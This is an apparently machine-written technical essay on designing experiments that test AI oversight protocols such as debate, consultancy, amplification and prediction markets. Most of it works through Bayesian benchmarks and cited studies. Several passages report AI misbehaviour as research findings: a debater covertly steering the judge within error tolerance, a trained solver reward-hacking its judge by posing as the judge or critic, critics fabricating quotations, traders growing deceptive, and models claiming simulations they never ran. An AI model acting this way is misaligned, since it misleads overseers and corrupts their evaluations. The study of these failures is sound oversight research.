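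In the five-signal example, this rule gives the right answer 81% of the time with one signal per side. Under the earlier rules, an ideal reader was right 58% of the time with one signal per side and 75% with two. The earlier example treated the signals as interchangeable, so it didn't matter which one a debater showed. Here the signals are numbered, the judge announces the rule in advance, and both debaters know all five signals and play perfectly. Real participants may not play so well, but there are only about a million turn-taking rules of this kind for five signals, so a computer can test them all against the strategies that debaters actually use.

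Heckett considers a politician who asks two economists for four historical examples each. One economist has 32 examples to choose from and the other has eight, so both can supply four. To find out who had more choice, the politician can announce an arbitrary preference, such as for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more examples is more likely to satisfy it.

One such rule ranks all possible examples at random, announces the ranking and favours whoever shows the highest-ranked one. If each economist shows a single example, the economist with 32 examples wins 80% of the time. In the five-signal debate, the same rule would be right 70% of the time, since the winner is whoever holds the top-ranked signal. It is less accurate than the turn-taking rule, but it doesn't require the debaters to know each other's signals. Heckett proves that much lower error rates are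 possible when the debaters have this knowledge, though finding a perfect rule can be computationally very hard.

People treat some replies as stronger than others for no obvious reason. Glazer and Rubinstein asked students to imagine a debate about whether education had improved in most capital cities. An opponent had just shown that it had declined in Bangkok, and the student could reply with an improvement in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's example was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. These tests were informal, but judges might well share this preference for nearby cities. If signals have names or places attached, the experimenter should assign those labels at random, so that a debater doesn't win merely by having a signal that sounds more relevant.

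### Cross-examination

Fluet and Lanzi show that questioning an opponent to expose hidden evidence can make verdicts worse. In their model, a plaintiff and a defendant invest in looking for evidence. There is always a weak item, which in their numerical example points to the truth 70% of the time. Half the time there is also a decisive item. A plaintiff who finds both may show only the weak one, and will get away with it if the defendant's search failed. Cross-examination gives the judge an imperfect indication of whether the plaintiff is hiding something. In re-examination, the plaintiff's lawyer then asks further questions to counter the effect of the cross-examination.

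| Procedure | Plaintiff finds the evidence | Defendant finds it | Honest plaintiff discredited | Dishonest plaintiff exposed | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No questioning | 85.6% | 50.3% | – | – | 76.8% |
| Cross-examination only | 79.4% | 30.8% | 44.0% | 84.9% | 73.7% |
| Cross-examination and re-examination | 84.4% | 41.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 77.4% |

A judge with direct access to the evidence would be right 85% of the time. Cross-examination alone exposes most dishonest plaintiffs but also discredits 44% of honest ones, because the defendant's lawyer wants the plaintiff to fail either way. The lawyer chooses questions so harsh that when the plaintiff fails, the judge is undecided, and in the model an undecided judge rules for the defendant. Either verdict is then equally likely to be right, so the questioning itself does not make the judge more accurate, and it lowers accuracy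 indirectly by discouraging both sides from looking for evidence.

Re-examination mostly protects honest plaintiffs, but the improvement over no questioning is small. Under a different assumption about what questioning can reveal, accuracy was 76.0% with both stages of questioning and 76.8% with none.

In most designed tests, the experimenter gives the debaters their signals, so they cannot respond by searching less. In that case, the model predicts that cross-examination alone will not change the accuracy of an ideal judge and that adding a right of reply will improve it. An experiment could test both predictions directly, but to study the loss of effort it would have to make debaters pay for their signals, as the law students did. Consultancy may avoid part of the problem because the judge asks the questions. In Fluet and Lanzi's model, a neutral questioner with access to the same tests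 does as well as cross-examination followed by re-examination.

### Fines, reasons and checks

Boudreau and McCubbins tested several of these rules with 324 students. Participants had 60 seconds to choose between two answers to a maths problem. They earned 50 cents for a right answer, lost 50 cents for a wrong one, and could leave the problem blank. Before they answered, two other participants who knew the solution each told them "a" or "b". One of these experts earned money when the person answering was right and the other when that person was wrong, but the person answering did not know which expert was which.

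The table shows some of the results. The change in truth-telling is relative to experts who faced no extra rules, and the other changes are relative to participants who worked alone. "n.s." marks a change that could easily be due to chance.

| Rule | Change in experts' truth-telling (points) | Change in correct answers (points) | Change in earnings per problem (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements only | – | +14 (n.s.) | +5.6 (n.s.) |
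| Experts exchange reasons | −11 (n.s.) | +44 | +12.9 |
| 50% chance of a check | +5 (n.s.) | +23 | +0.7 (n.s.) |
| 50% chance of a check, $1 fine if caught | +41 | +46 | +19.0 |
| $1 fine for every lie | +41 | +51 | +23.0 |
| $15 fine for every lie | +44 | +56 | +29.0 |

Earnings are a better guide than the share of correct answers, because a blank counted as incorrect but cost nothing. Participants who tossed a coin instead of leaving a problem blank would get more answers right without earning more on average. This may be why a 50% chance of a check raised the share of correct answers by 23 points but raised earnings by less than a cent.

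A check with no fine did little to make the experts honest. When the experimenter caught a lie, the experimenter silently replaced it with the correct answer, and the liar lost nothing. Adding a $1 fine made the experts much more honest, even though an expert could gain up to $5.50 by misleading a typical group. An oversight experiment that allows checks should therefore specify what happens to a debater caught lying.

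The exchange of reasons most resembles AI debate. Each expert had up to three turns, and participants read the transcript before answering. Participants did better than they did alone, even though the dishonest expert lied every time. Cheap-talk theory predicts no improvement, but Boudreau and McCubbins allow for an exception when a reason is clear enough for the listener to verify the answer. Participants can check a maths argument this way, unlike a bare claim about the colour of a hidden card. The judge checked the critic's objection to the tree-building program in the same way.

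### When a few checks make the judge worse

Limited checking can also harm a judge who would have done well without it. In one test, Llama 3.3 70B models debated 106 questions about three invented worlds. The judge had not read the descriptions of these worlds but could ask another model whether the text supported a particular claim. Each figure for zero to five checks comes from 318 debates:

| Checks allowed | Dishonest debater beats 70B judge | Dishonest debater beats 8B judge |
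|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| 2 | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| 5 | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but in only 39 debates. Among the debates that judges got right without checks and wrong with them, the larger judge's most common problem was that the checking model wrongly rejected something the honest debater had said. For example, it answered "no" when the text did not mention the point. The smaller judge more often checked a true but irrelevant statement by the dishonest debater and gave that debater too much credit.

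A designed test can isolate both errors. Suppose the rules prevent lying, each debater shows one equally reliable card, and the judge can check one of them. Confirming that A's card is genuine tells the judge nothing new, because the rules already guarantee that both cards are genuine. The judge should still give each side a 50% chance of being right, and any shift towards A measures how much the judge overvalues confirmation.

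For the other error, the checker's reliability has to be part of the signal structure. Suppose a claim is 95% likely to be true, and the checker gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. If it rejects the claim, the probability that the claim is true is still

(0.95 × 0.1) / (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9) = 0.095 / 0.140 = 68%

A judge who treats the rejection as final will discard a claim that is probably true.

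The experimenter also has to decide whether judges choose which claims to check or follow a fixed rule. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) studies a listener who can check only one of two facts, with a rule that specifies which one to check after each possible message. Fixing such a rule in advance makes the ideal reader's posterior much easier to compute, because what gets checked no longer depends on the judge's habits. Letting judges choose is more realistic, and comparing the two versions would show how much accuracy judges lose by checking the wrong claims.

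Checks can also change what the speakers reveal. In the theoretical model of *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a sender addresses many receivers who can each spend resources to verify the truth. When verification takes fewer resources, the sender's best public message becomes less informative, because receivers are more likely to check strong claims. The model has many receivers instead of one judge, but its result is a good reason to record how much evidence the debaters show under each checking rule.

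### Honest evidence with a hidden purpose

A debater can follow every rule, win with true evidence and still use the debate to influence the judge about something else. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, analyse this mathematically in a protocol where one debater reports a series of probabilities and the other can challenge any of them. The judge has to tolerate small errors in each report. A debater who shifts every report slightly in the same direction can stay within that tolerance while conveying information about a question the judge never asked. The amount conveyed can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking whether the reports err consistently in one direction over several rounds, which reduces the problem but gives the judge more work.

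An experimenter could look for a similar effect by adding a second hidden state. Suppose each card about the box's colour also carries a mark that indicates, with 60% reliability, whether the box is heavy or light. Both weights are equally likely, and the marks are independent. A debater arguing for "red" who holds many red cards can choose to show three with "heavy" marks. The verdict on colour may be sound, but a naive judge will think the box is 77% likely to be heavy. To detect this, the experimenter needs to ask the judge about both weight and colour before and after the debate.

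## Testing amplification and markets, where each agent knows a part

In amplification and markets, several agents each know part of the answer, and someone has to combine the parts correctly even if all the agents are honest. This differs from debate and consultancy, where the judge's main difficulty is that an interested party chooses the evidence. An experimenter can test the combining step by giving the agents different signals and calculating what the signals imply together.

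### Two helpers who share a signal

Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be right, and three independent signals each point to the right answer with probability 0.7. Helper 1 sees signals 1 and 2, and helper 2 sees signals 2 and 3. Each honestly reports a probability for A to a coordinator, who sees no signals. Signal 2 is like a source that both helpers have read.

If all three signals favour A, each helper has odds of (7/3)², or 5.4 to 1, and reports 0.845. A coordinator who treats the reports as independent multiplies the odds and gets 29.6 to 1, which is a probability of 0.967. This counts signal 2 twice. The ideal posterior uses each signal once, and is 0.927. Dividing the product by the odds from the shared signal corrects the mistake:

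5.44 × 5.44 / 2.33 = 12.7 to 1, or 0.927

If only the shared signal favours A, each helper has one signal for each side and reports 0.50, so multiplying the reports also gives 0.50. But two of the three signals favour B, so the ideal posterior for A is 0.30.

| Signals 1, 2 and 3 favour | Helper 1 reports | Helper 2 reports | Odds multiplied | Ideal posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, A, A | 0.845 | 0.845 | 0.967 | 0.927 |
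| A, A, B | 0.845 | 0.500 | 0.845 | 0.700 |
| A, B, A | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.700 |
| B, A, B | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.300 |

The other four patterns are the same as these with the helpers or the answers swapped.

A coordinator who knows the signal structure can avoid the errors in the top two rows. A report of 0.845 means signals 1 and 2 both favour A, so if helper 2 reports 0.50, signal 3 must favour B. In the bottom two rows, the reports are identical but the ideal posteriors differ. Both helpers report 0.50 in 21% of rounds, and the coordinator can then do no better than 0.50.

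Averaging over all draws gives these results:

| Method | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| All three signals pooled | 0.784 | 0.482 |
| Ideal coordinator, reports only | 0.742 | 0.499 |
| Helpers' probabilities averaged | 0.742 | 0.511 |
| Helpers' odds multiplied | 0.742 | 0.534 |

A coordinator that multiplies the odds is as accurate as an ideal one, but overconfident. Averaging does slightly better here, but it failed badly in the earlier example where four agents shared two misleading cards.

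As in that example, asking the helpers for their signals would eliminate the loss. So would letting helper 2 read helper 1's report before answering. Helper 2 knows signal 2, so it can work out signal 1 from helper 1's probability and always reach the ideal posterior. This avoids the cascades of the urn experiment because helper 1 reports a probability, which reveals more than a verdict would.

### Do people notice the overlap?

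Enke and Zimmermann (2013), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with people. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container, and earned more for accurate estimates. Four computers, A to D, each drew a noisy estimate of the number. Some participants received the four estimates directly. Others received A's estimate and three reports, each giving the average of A's estimate and one other computer's.

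In one round, the four estimates were 12, 9, 10 and 0. Participants with overlapping information saw 12, 10.5, 11 and 6. They could recover the second estimate by doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12, and the third and fourth the same way. The original estimates average 7.75, but the displayed numbers average 9.88 because they give too much weight to A's estimate of 12.

The true number was 10, so anyone who made the mistake came closer to the truth than someone who reasoned correctly. Comparing the answer with 7.75 is the only way to identify the error.

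A score of 0 means a participant calculated correctly, and 1 means they took every number at face value. The median score was 0.68 among participants with overlapping information and 0.05 among those with the unmixed estimates. When Enke and Zimmermann tripled the payments, the median with overlapping information was still 0.65. Participants also didn't improve over ten rounds. In a statistical model with two types of participant, an estimated 17% were close to the correct calculation and the other 83% averaged 0.79.

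In a version with a simpler information structure, the median fell to zero. The published paper, Enke and Zimmermann (2019), also reports that drawing people's attention to the correlation had large effects. This suggests that many participants could do the arithmetic but didn't notice that they needed to. In an amplification experiment, it would therefore be useful to compare a coordinator who receives only the rules with one who is also reminded that the helpers share a signal.

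Trading did not remove the error in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment, where participants traded an asset worth the true number. Prices were too high when overlap made traders too optimistic, and too low when it made them too pessimistic. Traders who neglected the overlap more earned less, but their losses did not correct the price.

The same mistake can affect a judge whose information overlaps with an AI adviser's. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who treats the adviser's signal as independent of their own. When the signals overlap, the adviser has less to add, and the person counts the shared information twice.

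### AI models as coordinators

*Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested how well AI models combine partly overlapping evidence. Each question had a hidden yes-or-no state and two sources, which each issued three reports. Each report had a 65% chance of being right. The study used four levels of overlap between the errors in one source's reports, from independent errors to exact copies. Three agreeing reports from one source are worth three independent reports if their errors are independent, 1.70 and 1.27 at the two middle levels, and one if they are copies.

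The prompt contained all six reports and every probability needed for the calculation. Claude Opus 5.5 came within 0.001 of the exact posterior on all but two of the 2,976 questions, and GPT-6.1 Sol on all but one. Claude Haiku 5.5 overcounted, giving three identical copies of a report about the weight of 2.9 independent reports. GPT-6 Luna's answers were too close to the prior and often just repeated it. The two weaker models ran without extended reasoning, which may explain part of the difference.

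A common remedy for double counting is to tell the model to count each source once. Shao and colleagues told the models to use only the earliest report from each source. Opus and Sol obeyed almost perfectly, but when the errors were independent, this meant discarding good evidence, and their average squared distance from the exact posterior rose from almost zero to 0.044. The instruction helped Haiku when the reports were copies and hurt it by about the same amount when they were independent. An experimenter who checked only whether the coordinator followed the instruction would have rated Opus and Sol highest, even though the instruction harmed them most.

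These results show that the strongest models can do the calculation when someone supplies all the numbers. In a smaller test, the researchers described the overlap in words and left out some of the probabilities. Opus then matched the full-information posterior on 319 of 998 questions and Sol on 435, compared with all 998 before. Some of this drop was unavoidable, because that posterior uses information the models no longer had. A coordinator in real use would usually have to estimate the overlap too.

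### Evidence that means nothing on its own

Suppose a hidden box is equally likely to be red or blue. Helper 1 sees the result of a fair coin flip that is independent of the box. Helper 2 learns only whether the coin matches the box, where heads matches red and tails matches blue. Each helper alone should give red a probability of 50%, but together they can work out the colour with certainty. For example, if the coin landed heads and matches the box, the box is red.

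No way of combining the helpers' probabilities can solve this, because both always report 50%. *Information Limits and Attractor Dynamics in Economies of Frontier LLM Agents* (Qian, 2026) tested a case with this structure using Claude Opus 4.8. Copies of the model that saw only one signal reported 50%, which was correct. A copy that saw both signals recovered 90% of the available information, while multiplying the separate reports recovered none.

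An amplification test should include at least one question of this kind. If a protocol solves the question about the three overlapping signals but fails this one, it is combining its helpers' conclusions and losing evidence that matters only when pieced together. The remedy is again to ask the helpers what they saw.

Qian found that, even with independent signals, the model's answer when it saw several signals together could differ considerably from the product of its answers to each one separately. The experimenter should therefore also give all the signals to one copy of the model. If that copy misses the ideal posterior, the coordinator's errors are partly due to the model's handling of probabilities.

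### Pooling evidence through a price

In a prediction market, traders buy and sell shares that pay a fixed amount if a particular answer turns out to be right. If a Yes share pays £1, a price of 75p implies a 75% probability of Yes. A market can serve as an oversight protocol if AI systems with different information trade in it and the judge takes the final price as the verdict.

Markets with few traders may have nobody to trade with. The economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule solves this by having a program buy and sell at a price set by a formula. With the setting that Galanis used, the price of Yes is

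e^(0.01*y*) / (e^(0.01*y*) + e^(0.01*n*))

where *y* and *n* are the numbers of Yes and No shares outstanding. Buying Yes raises its price, and each further share moves the price by a predictable amount.

Under this rule, a trader who moves the price from *p* to *r* makes £100 × ln(*r*/*p*) if the answer is Yes, and £100 × ln((1 − *r*)/(1 − *p*)) if it is No. A negative result is a loss. Suppose the price is 0.50 and a trader believes that Yes has a probability of 0.75:

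| Trader moves price to | Profit if Yes | Profit if No | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | £18.2 | −£22.3 | £8.1 |
| 0.75 | £40.5 | −£69.3 | £13.1 |
| 0.90 | £58.8 | −£160.9 | £3.8 |

The rule pays a trader £100 for each unit by which its trade lowers the market's log loss, a measure of forecast error. The trader therefore does best by moving the price to exactly what it believes.

When the two helpers trade in this market and all three signals favour A, helper 1 moves the price of A to 0.845. Helper 2 infers signal 1 from that price, adds its own evidence and moves the price to 0.927. If only the shared signal favours A, helper 1 leaves the price at 0.50 and helper 2 moves it to 0.30. The market reaches the ideal posterior in both cases only if helper 2 allows for the shared signal. Otherwise, helper 2 counts that signal twice, like the careless coordinator.

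A trader who will trade again might hold back information to profit from it later. Michael Ostrovsky proved in 2012 that rational traders' information still ends up in the price, provided that the security is "separable". Roughly, this means that the price can never match every trader's own estimate while the answer is still uncertain. The coin and the box fail this condition because, at a price of 0.50, neither helper has a reason to trade. The price stays there even though together they know the answer.

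### Market making without a known answer

A prediction market can pay its traders only when somebody learns the right answer. In a designed test, the experimenter already knows the answer, but in real oversight people may never learn it. Evan Hubinger's proposal, *AI safety via market making* (2020), avoids this problem by using a human's opinion in place of the truth.

One model predicts what the human will eventually think about a question. A second model, the adversary, then writes an argument to move the human's opinion as far as possible from that prediction. The first model is given the argument and predicts again, and this repeats until the predictions stop changing. If the predictor outputs 60% and the adversary can produce an argument that would raise the human's belief to 80%, then 60% was not a stable answer. After training, the developer discards the adversary and uses the predictor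 to answer questions.

The adversary must care only about its current step, because otherwise it could release its information in small pieces and collect a reward for each. Hubinger argues that this restriction may be easier to enforce than the corresponding one in debate. He also expects the final answer to reflect every argument that could change the human's mind, whereas a debate covers only the arguments for two positions.

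Hubinger accepts that the human could settle on a stable but false answer if false arguments are more convincing. A commenter on the proposal adds that the adversary looks for the most persuasive arguments, which may not be the most relevant, and that debate could in principle settle questions too large for the human to examine this way. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) develops market making for groups of language models and presents it as a possible alternative to debate.

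An experimenter could test Hubinger's proposal directly by giving the adversary a set of signals it can show but not alter, then comparing the predictor's final answer with the ideal posterior. If the judge neglects overlap, the predictor should learn to predict the judge's mistake.

### Three AI traders and three signals

Galanis ran 4,076 prediction markets with AI traders. Each market had three traders and three independent signals that were equally likely to be Yes or No. One signal, for example, answered the question "Will sales in country A exceed 1 million?" The market question was about a company's profits, and every trader knew the rule that determined its answer from the three signals. The traders took turns in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds.

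The benchmark is what happens if each trader in turn moves the price to its own best estimate and everyone knows this:

| Structure | Each trader sees | Answer is Yes if | Actual signals | Benchmark prices | Median probability on the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own signal | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 | Almost 1 |
| Medium | Its own signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.5, 0 | Almost 1 |
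| Hard | Its own signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.5, 1 | 0.73 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |

In the easy structure, trader 1 has a Yes, and at least one of the other two signals must also be Yes for the answer to be Yes, so the right price is 0.75. If trader 1 had a No, the right price would be 0.25. Trader 2 can therefore tell from the price that trader 1 has a Yes. Trader 2 also has a Yes, so it moves the price to 1.

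In the very hard structure, trader 1 sees that signals 2 and 3 are both Yes. The answer is then the opposite of trader 1's own signal, which it can't see, so trader 1 sets the price at 0.5. The others can infer that signals 2 and 3 are not both No, because trader 1 would have set the price at 0 if they were. Trader 2 sees that signals 1 and 3 are Yes, and also chooses 0.5.

Although the price hasn't moved, trader 3 can now work out its own signal. Suppose signal 3 were No. Signal 2 would then have to be Yes, because trader 1's price ruled out both signals 2 and 3 being No. Trader 2 could have worked this out and would have known the answer from signal 1, so it would have set the price at 1 or 0. It chose 0.5, so signal 3 must be Yes. Trader 3 can see that the other two signals are also Yes, so all three are Yes and the price should fall to 0.

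In the median market, the AI traders never got this far. Galanis notes that none of them seemed to recognise the dirty faces puzzle, even though each model could describe it fairly accurately when asked separately.

The markets were less safe than the medians suggest. In the first 1,772 markets, median log loss was 0.09, but the mean was 5.18, much worse than the 0.693 for a constant price of 0.5. A few markets ended with almost no probability on the truth, and log loss exaggerates such failures. But mean squared error was also slightly worse than for a constant price of 0.5, at 0.266 against 0.25. A supervisor who relied on these prices would usually have done well but sometimes been confidently wrong.

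Another limitation is that each structure used only one set of actual signals. The weakest teams' prices drifted towards 0.75 in both the hard and the very hard structures. This looked fairly good in the hard structure, where the answer was always Yes, and bad in the very hard one, where it was always No. Drawing the signals at random in every round would have separated skill from a habit of bidding high.

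### Messages, longer markets and strategic instructions

Letting traders post public comments in some markets made no detectable difference to accuracy. If all three traders had stated what they saw, anyone could have worked out the answer, even in the hardest structure. The experiment could have detected a change of 0.83 in mean log loss, about 7% of the standard deviation, so it rules out a large average effect.

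Changing the number of rounds made no detectable difference either, nor did telling traders to maximise profits over the whole market instead of the current round. The evidence on this instruction is weaker in the hard structure, where the test could have missed an effect as large as the median error. Theory predicts that none of these changes will have an effect, but it assumes rational traders who would always find the answer. In the hardest structure, the changes made no difference because the traders failed with or without them.

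The traders had a reason to withhold their signals, because revealing one could let someone else profit from it. Their public comments averaged 40 words and their private notes 83.5. Galanis had another model classify the comments as truthful, withholding or lying. Markets could last three, six or nine rounds, and traders revealed more in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when they knew the market would last nine. They didn't reliably reveal more in their own last turn, when honesty could no longer reduce their profit. This looks more like a reaction to the familiar numbers 3, 6 and 9 than a plan.

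Helpers in an amplification protocol don't compete for profit, so the result is weak evidence about whether messages would help them. An experimenter could test this by running the same structures with a shared reward. Structured communication did substantially improve the hidden-profile groups that Li and colleagues tested, where agents were not trading against each other.

In a second wave of 1,728 markets, traders received a summary of the earlier findings, including that comments had made no difference. Accuracy didn't improve, and traders became more secretive and deceptive in their comments.

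### Newer models were less often confidently wrong

The first two waves, in January 2026, used Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and two small open-weight models, Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 8B. Galanis formed eight teams of three identical models and four mixed teams. Teams with higher scores on a general index of AI capability had lower average errors, mainly because fewer of their markets ended at a price far from the correct one.

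In April 2026, Galanis ran another 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models did better in the first three structures. In the medium structure, every market ended within 0.1 of the truth, compared with 69.3% in the first wave. In the very hard structure, they found the answer no more often than earlier models:

| Final price in the very hard structure | All first-wave teams | Four strongest first-wave teams | April teams |
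|---|---|---|---|
| Within 0.1 of the truth | 18.7% | 22.2% | 16.7% |
| Within 0.1 of 0.5 | 37.6% | 56.2% | 66.0% |
| More than 0.9 from the truth | 30.3% | 9.0% | 10.4% |

The April models usually hedged where weaker teams were often confidently wrong. The strongest teams from January usually hedged too, which suggests that the change comes with capability. Galanis calls hedging harmless for a trader but unhelpful for someone who reads the price to learn the answer. It could be useful for oversight, since a judge can send a question priced at 0.5 to an expert but has no reason to check one priced at 0.99.

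Stronger models now exist, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, which Shao and colleagues tested. Their tests required exact probability calculations but no inference from other agents' behaviour, so they don't show whether these models would solve the hardest market. Rerunning that market with these models would be inexpensive.

### When traders drop out

A price can also fail to reflect evidence because some of the agents who hold that evidence have little influence. In another of Qian's tests, three copies of Claude Opus 4.8 bet repeatedly on the same hidden fact. One saw it perfectly, and the other two had readings that were wrong 10% and 25% of the time. After 40 rounds, the best-informed agent held at least 99.9% of the money in all five runs.

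This didn't harm the forecast, because the winner already knew the answer. But if each agent held a different piece of the evidence, bankrupting the less informed agents would remove their evidence from the price. Luck can also decide who survives. Two agents with identical information ended with unequal wealth in two of the four runs Qian could score, because agents tended to bet everything and a single unlucky bet could ruin one of them. Giving every agent a fresh budget for each question would prevent both problems.

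Agents may also choose not to trade. In *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, Maresca (2026) ran markets with language-model traders on events whose true probability was known. Traders put about 75% of their wealth into a market that would settle in four days, but only 17% when settlement was two years away, since they could earn more elsewhere. Paying interest on their positions raised the two-year figure to 62%. The long wait biased prices by only 0.72 percentage points, but low participation could matter more when each trader holds a signal that nobody else has.

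Unreadable answers can produce what looks like an economic result. In Qian's first attempt at the betting market, the software could read only 36% of the agents' replies, and it replaced the rest with bets spread evenly over every outcome. Those replacements produced the market's apparent pattern of wealth. Qian found the fault through checks fixed in advance, and a revised answer format made every reply readable. Any experiment that substitutes a default answer should count how often it does so, because a substituted even bet looks the same as a bet from an agent that learned nothing.

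## Giving participants their goals and recording the judge's beliefs

The benchmarks in the worked examples assume that participants have particular goals. An ideal reader treats a missing signal as bad news only because a consultant who wanted to win would have shown a good signal. Comparing the judge's report with the ideal posterior makes sense only if the judge is trying to be accurate. The experimenter therefore has to give participants these goals and check that they pursue them.

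### Paying people to play their roles

Economists use money to give participants their goals. Vernon Smith set out the method, called induced value, in *Experimental economics* (1976). Suppose an experimenter wants to study a market in which one buyer values a good at exactly $5. The experimenter puts worthless tokens on sale and promises to pay the buyer $5 for one of them. Anyone who prefers more money to less will then pay up to $5 for a token, whatever their tastes.

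Smith later listed the conditions for this to work. Participants must always want more of the reward. The reward must depend on their actions in a way they understand, so a fee for turning up does not count. It must outweigh anything else they care about, such as boredom or effort. Participants should know only their own payments, so that envy and generosity don't affect their choices.

A debater or consultant could earn $10 times the judge's final probability for their side, but this may not outweigh a dislike of misleading people. In the five-signal example, a consultant who shows one favourable and one unfavourable signal, instead of two favourable ones, moves a naive judge from 0.845 to 0.50 and loses $3.45. Some people will accept such a loss, as a minority of senders seemed to do in Farina and colleagues' urn experiment. A few sessions with larger payments would show whether these people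 choose differently when more money is at stake.

The rule about private payments has to be partly relaxed, because a judge cannot account for the debaters' selective use of evidence without knowing that they earn money by winning. The exact amounts can stay private.

### Prompting and training AI debaters

Since money doesn't motivate an AI model, the experimenter can tell it in a prompt to win, or train it by rewarding whatever wins.

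Prompting a model to pursue a goal takes little effort, but the model may follow the instruction badly, as the models in the New York University pilots did when they had to defend wrong answers.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to show that training debaters to win can make a judge more accurate. The researchers trained Llama3-8B, a small open-weight model, to debate copies of itself about stories that the judge could not read. At each turn, the model wrote two alternative speeches, and the researchers played out the debate after each one. Training pushed the model towards the speech that left the judge more confident in the model's side. The researchers also trained a consultant, which had no opponent.

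Debate training raised the judge's accuracy by four percentage points, while consultancy training made no detectable difference. After training, the debater quoted 96% more words from the story. The trained consultant convinced the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but 98% of the material it quoted in its second speech repeated its first. GPT-4o, used as a second judge, agreed closely with the original judge about which debaters were more persuasive (a correlation of 0.98), but less closely about consultants (0.51). This suggests the consultant had learned tricks that worked on one particular judge.

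In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on competition mathematics, with a much weaker Gemini model as the judge. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model supplies the ratings. In the simple version, the trained model wrote solutions and earned a reward when the judge accepted them. In the debate version, the same model also played a critic, which earned whatever share of the reward the solver lost.

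Without a critic, the model learned to fool the judge by inserting comments in which it posed as the judge or the critic. By 60% of the way through training, nearly all its solutions contained such comments. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one, and then held steady. Training directly on the correct answers, which is possible only when they are known, gave 77.3% accuracy.

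The same experiments compared the effects of prompts and rewards. One prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions, and another told it to present the strongest case against every solution. After training, the critic behaved the same way with either prompt, raising both real gaps and petty objections, because it was rewarded for defeating the solution. The researchers also told some solvers to give wrong answers. Early in training, one wrote "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer", but the solvers learned to ignore the instruction and solve the problems.

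Behaviour that comes from a prompt may therefore not survive training. But a trained debater learns whatever beats its judge, which may have little to do with the evidence. When critics could write as much as they liked, they won almost every exchange through length, so the researchers limited them to 150 words or fewer. Against a weakened judge, critics made up quotations. Kenton and colleagues report that Wells and colleagues, who trained debaters on easier problems, also saw critics exploit the judge with spurious objections.

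Training can also change which rules matter. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found almost no benefit from rebuttals, but its debaters had no debate training. In the 2026 training experiments, a rebuttal again added nothing with the standard judge, but it helped when the researchers weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its answers to 50 words.

In a designed test, the experimenter often knows the best strategy and can measure how far a prompted model is from it. In the five-signal example, the experimenter can count how often a debater with at least two favourable signals shows two of them. If the debater does so 95% of the time, training could improve its choice of signals only slightly. A rate of 50% would make the results weak evidence of how well the protocol would work with a determined debater.

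### Checks before the main experiment

Participants should first answer questions about the rules, including how reliable each signal is, who sees it, how many signals a debater may show and what earns a reward. These questions shouldn't cover the inferences the experiment is meant to measure. For example, asking what it means when a consultant shows only one signal would train judges to draw the ideal inference.

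The next check is whether the judge can compute a posterior when it has all the signals. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) tested this with invented proteins. Each model received the prior probabilities of eight protein classes and a full description of how each class affected the measurements, then updated its beliefs over six experiments. Without extended reasoning, all five models' final probabilities for the true class were over 30 percentage points below those of an exact Bayesian program. Three of the models could also use extended reasoning, which brought their posteriors close to the exact ones.

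A harder version had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this but did badly when it couldn't run code. Without code, models either approximated too crudely or reported results from simulations they never ran. With code, Gemini matched the Bayesian program. A judge should therefore take this check with the same reasoning settings and tools it will have in the experiment. The check matters most for a judge chosen because it is weak, since *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) found that less capable models update less consistently with Bayes' rule.

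Filbry and colleagues generated new names and probabilities for every world, so the models could not have memorised the answers. A quick way to test for memorisation in a familiar puzzle is to describe the set-up without giving any signals. The model should then report the prior. If it confidently names an answer instead, it may have memorised that answer.

The experimenter also needs to know whether debaters keep to their assigned sides, which a second model can check by reading each speech and noting concessions. Even a debater that keeps to its side may argue better when it believes that side. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, asked four models for their views on moral and other contentious questions. They asked each of 300 questions five times, varying the wording, and kept only the 145 on which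 no model changed its answer. All four models were more persuasive when they argued for their own view. When the models could choose a side and learned that the judge was likely to disagree with them, they often switched to the judge's side.

A model has no opinion about the colour of a box until it sees its signals. To test whether that opinion affects its arguments, the experimenter can compare consultancies in which the consultant shows the same two signals but withholds different ones. An ideal reader who sees only the two shown signals reports 0.673 every time. If the judge trusts the consultant more when the hidden signals also favour its side, the consultant's wording is leaking information, and the calculated benchmark is too low for that judge.

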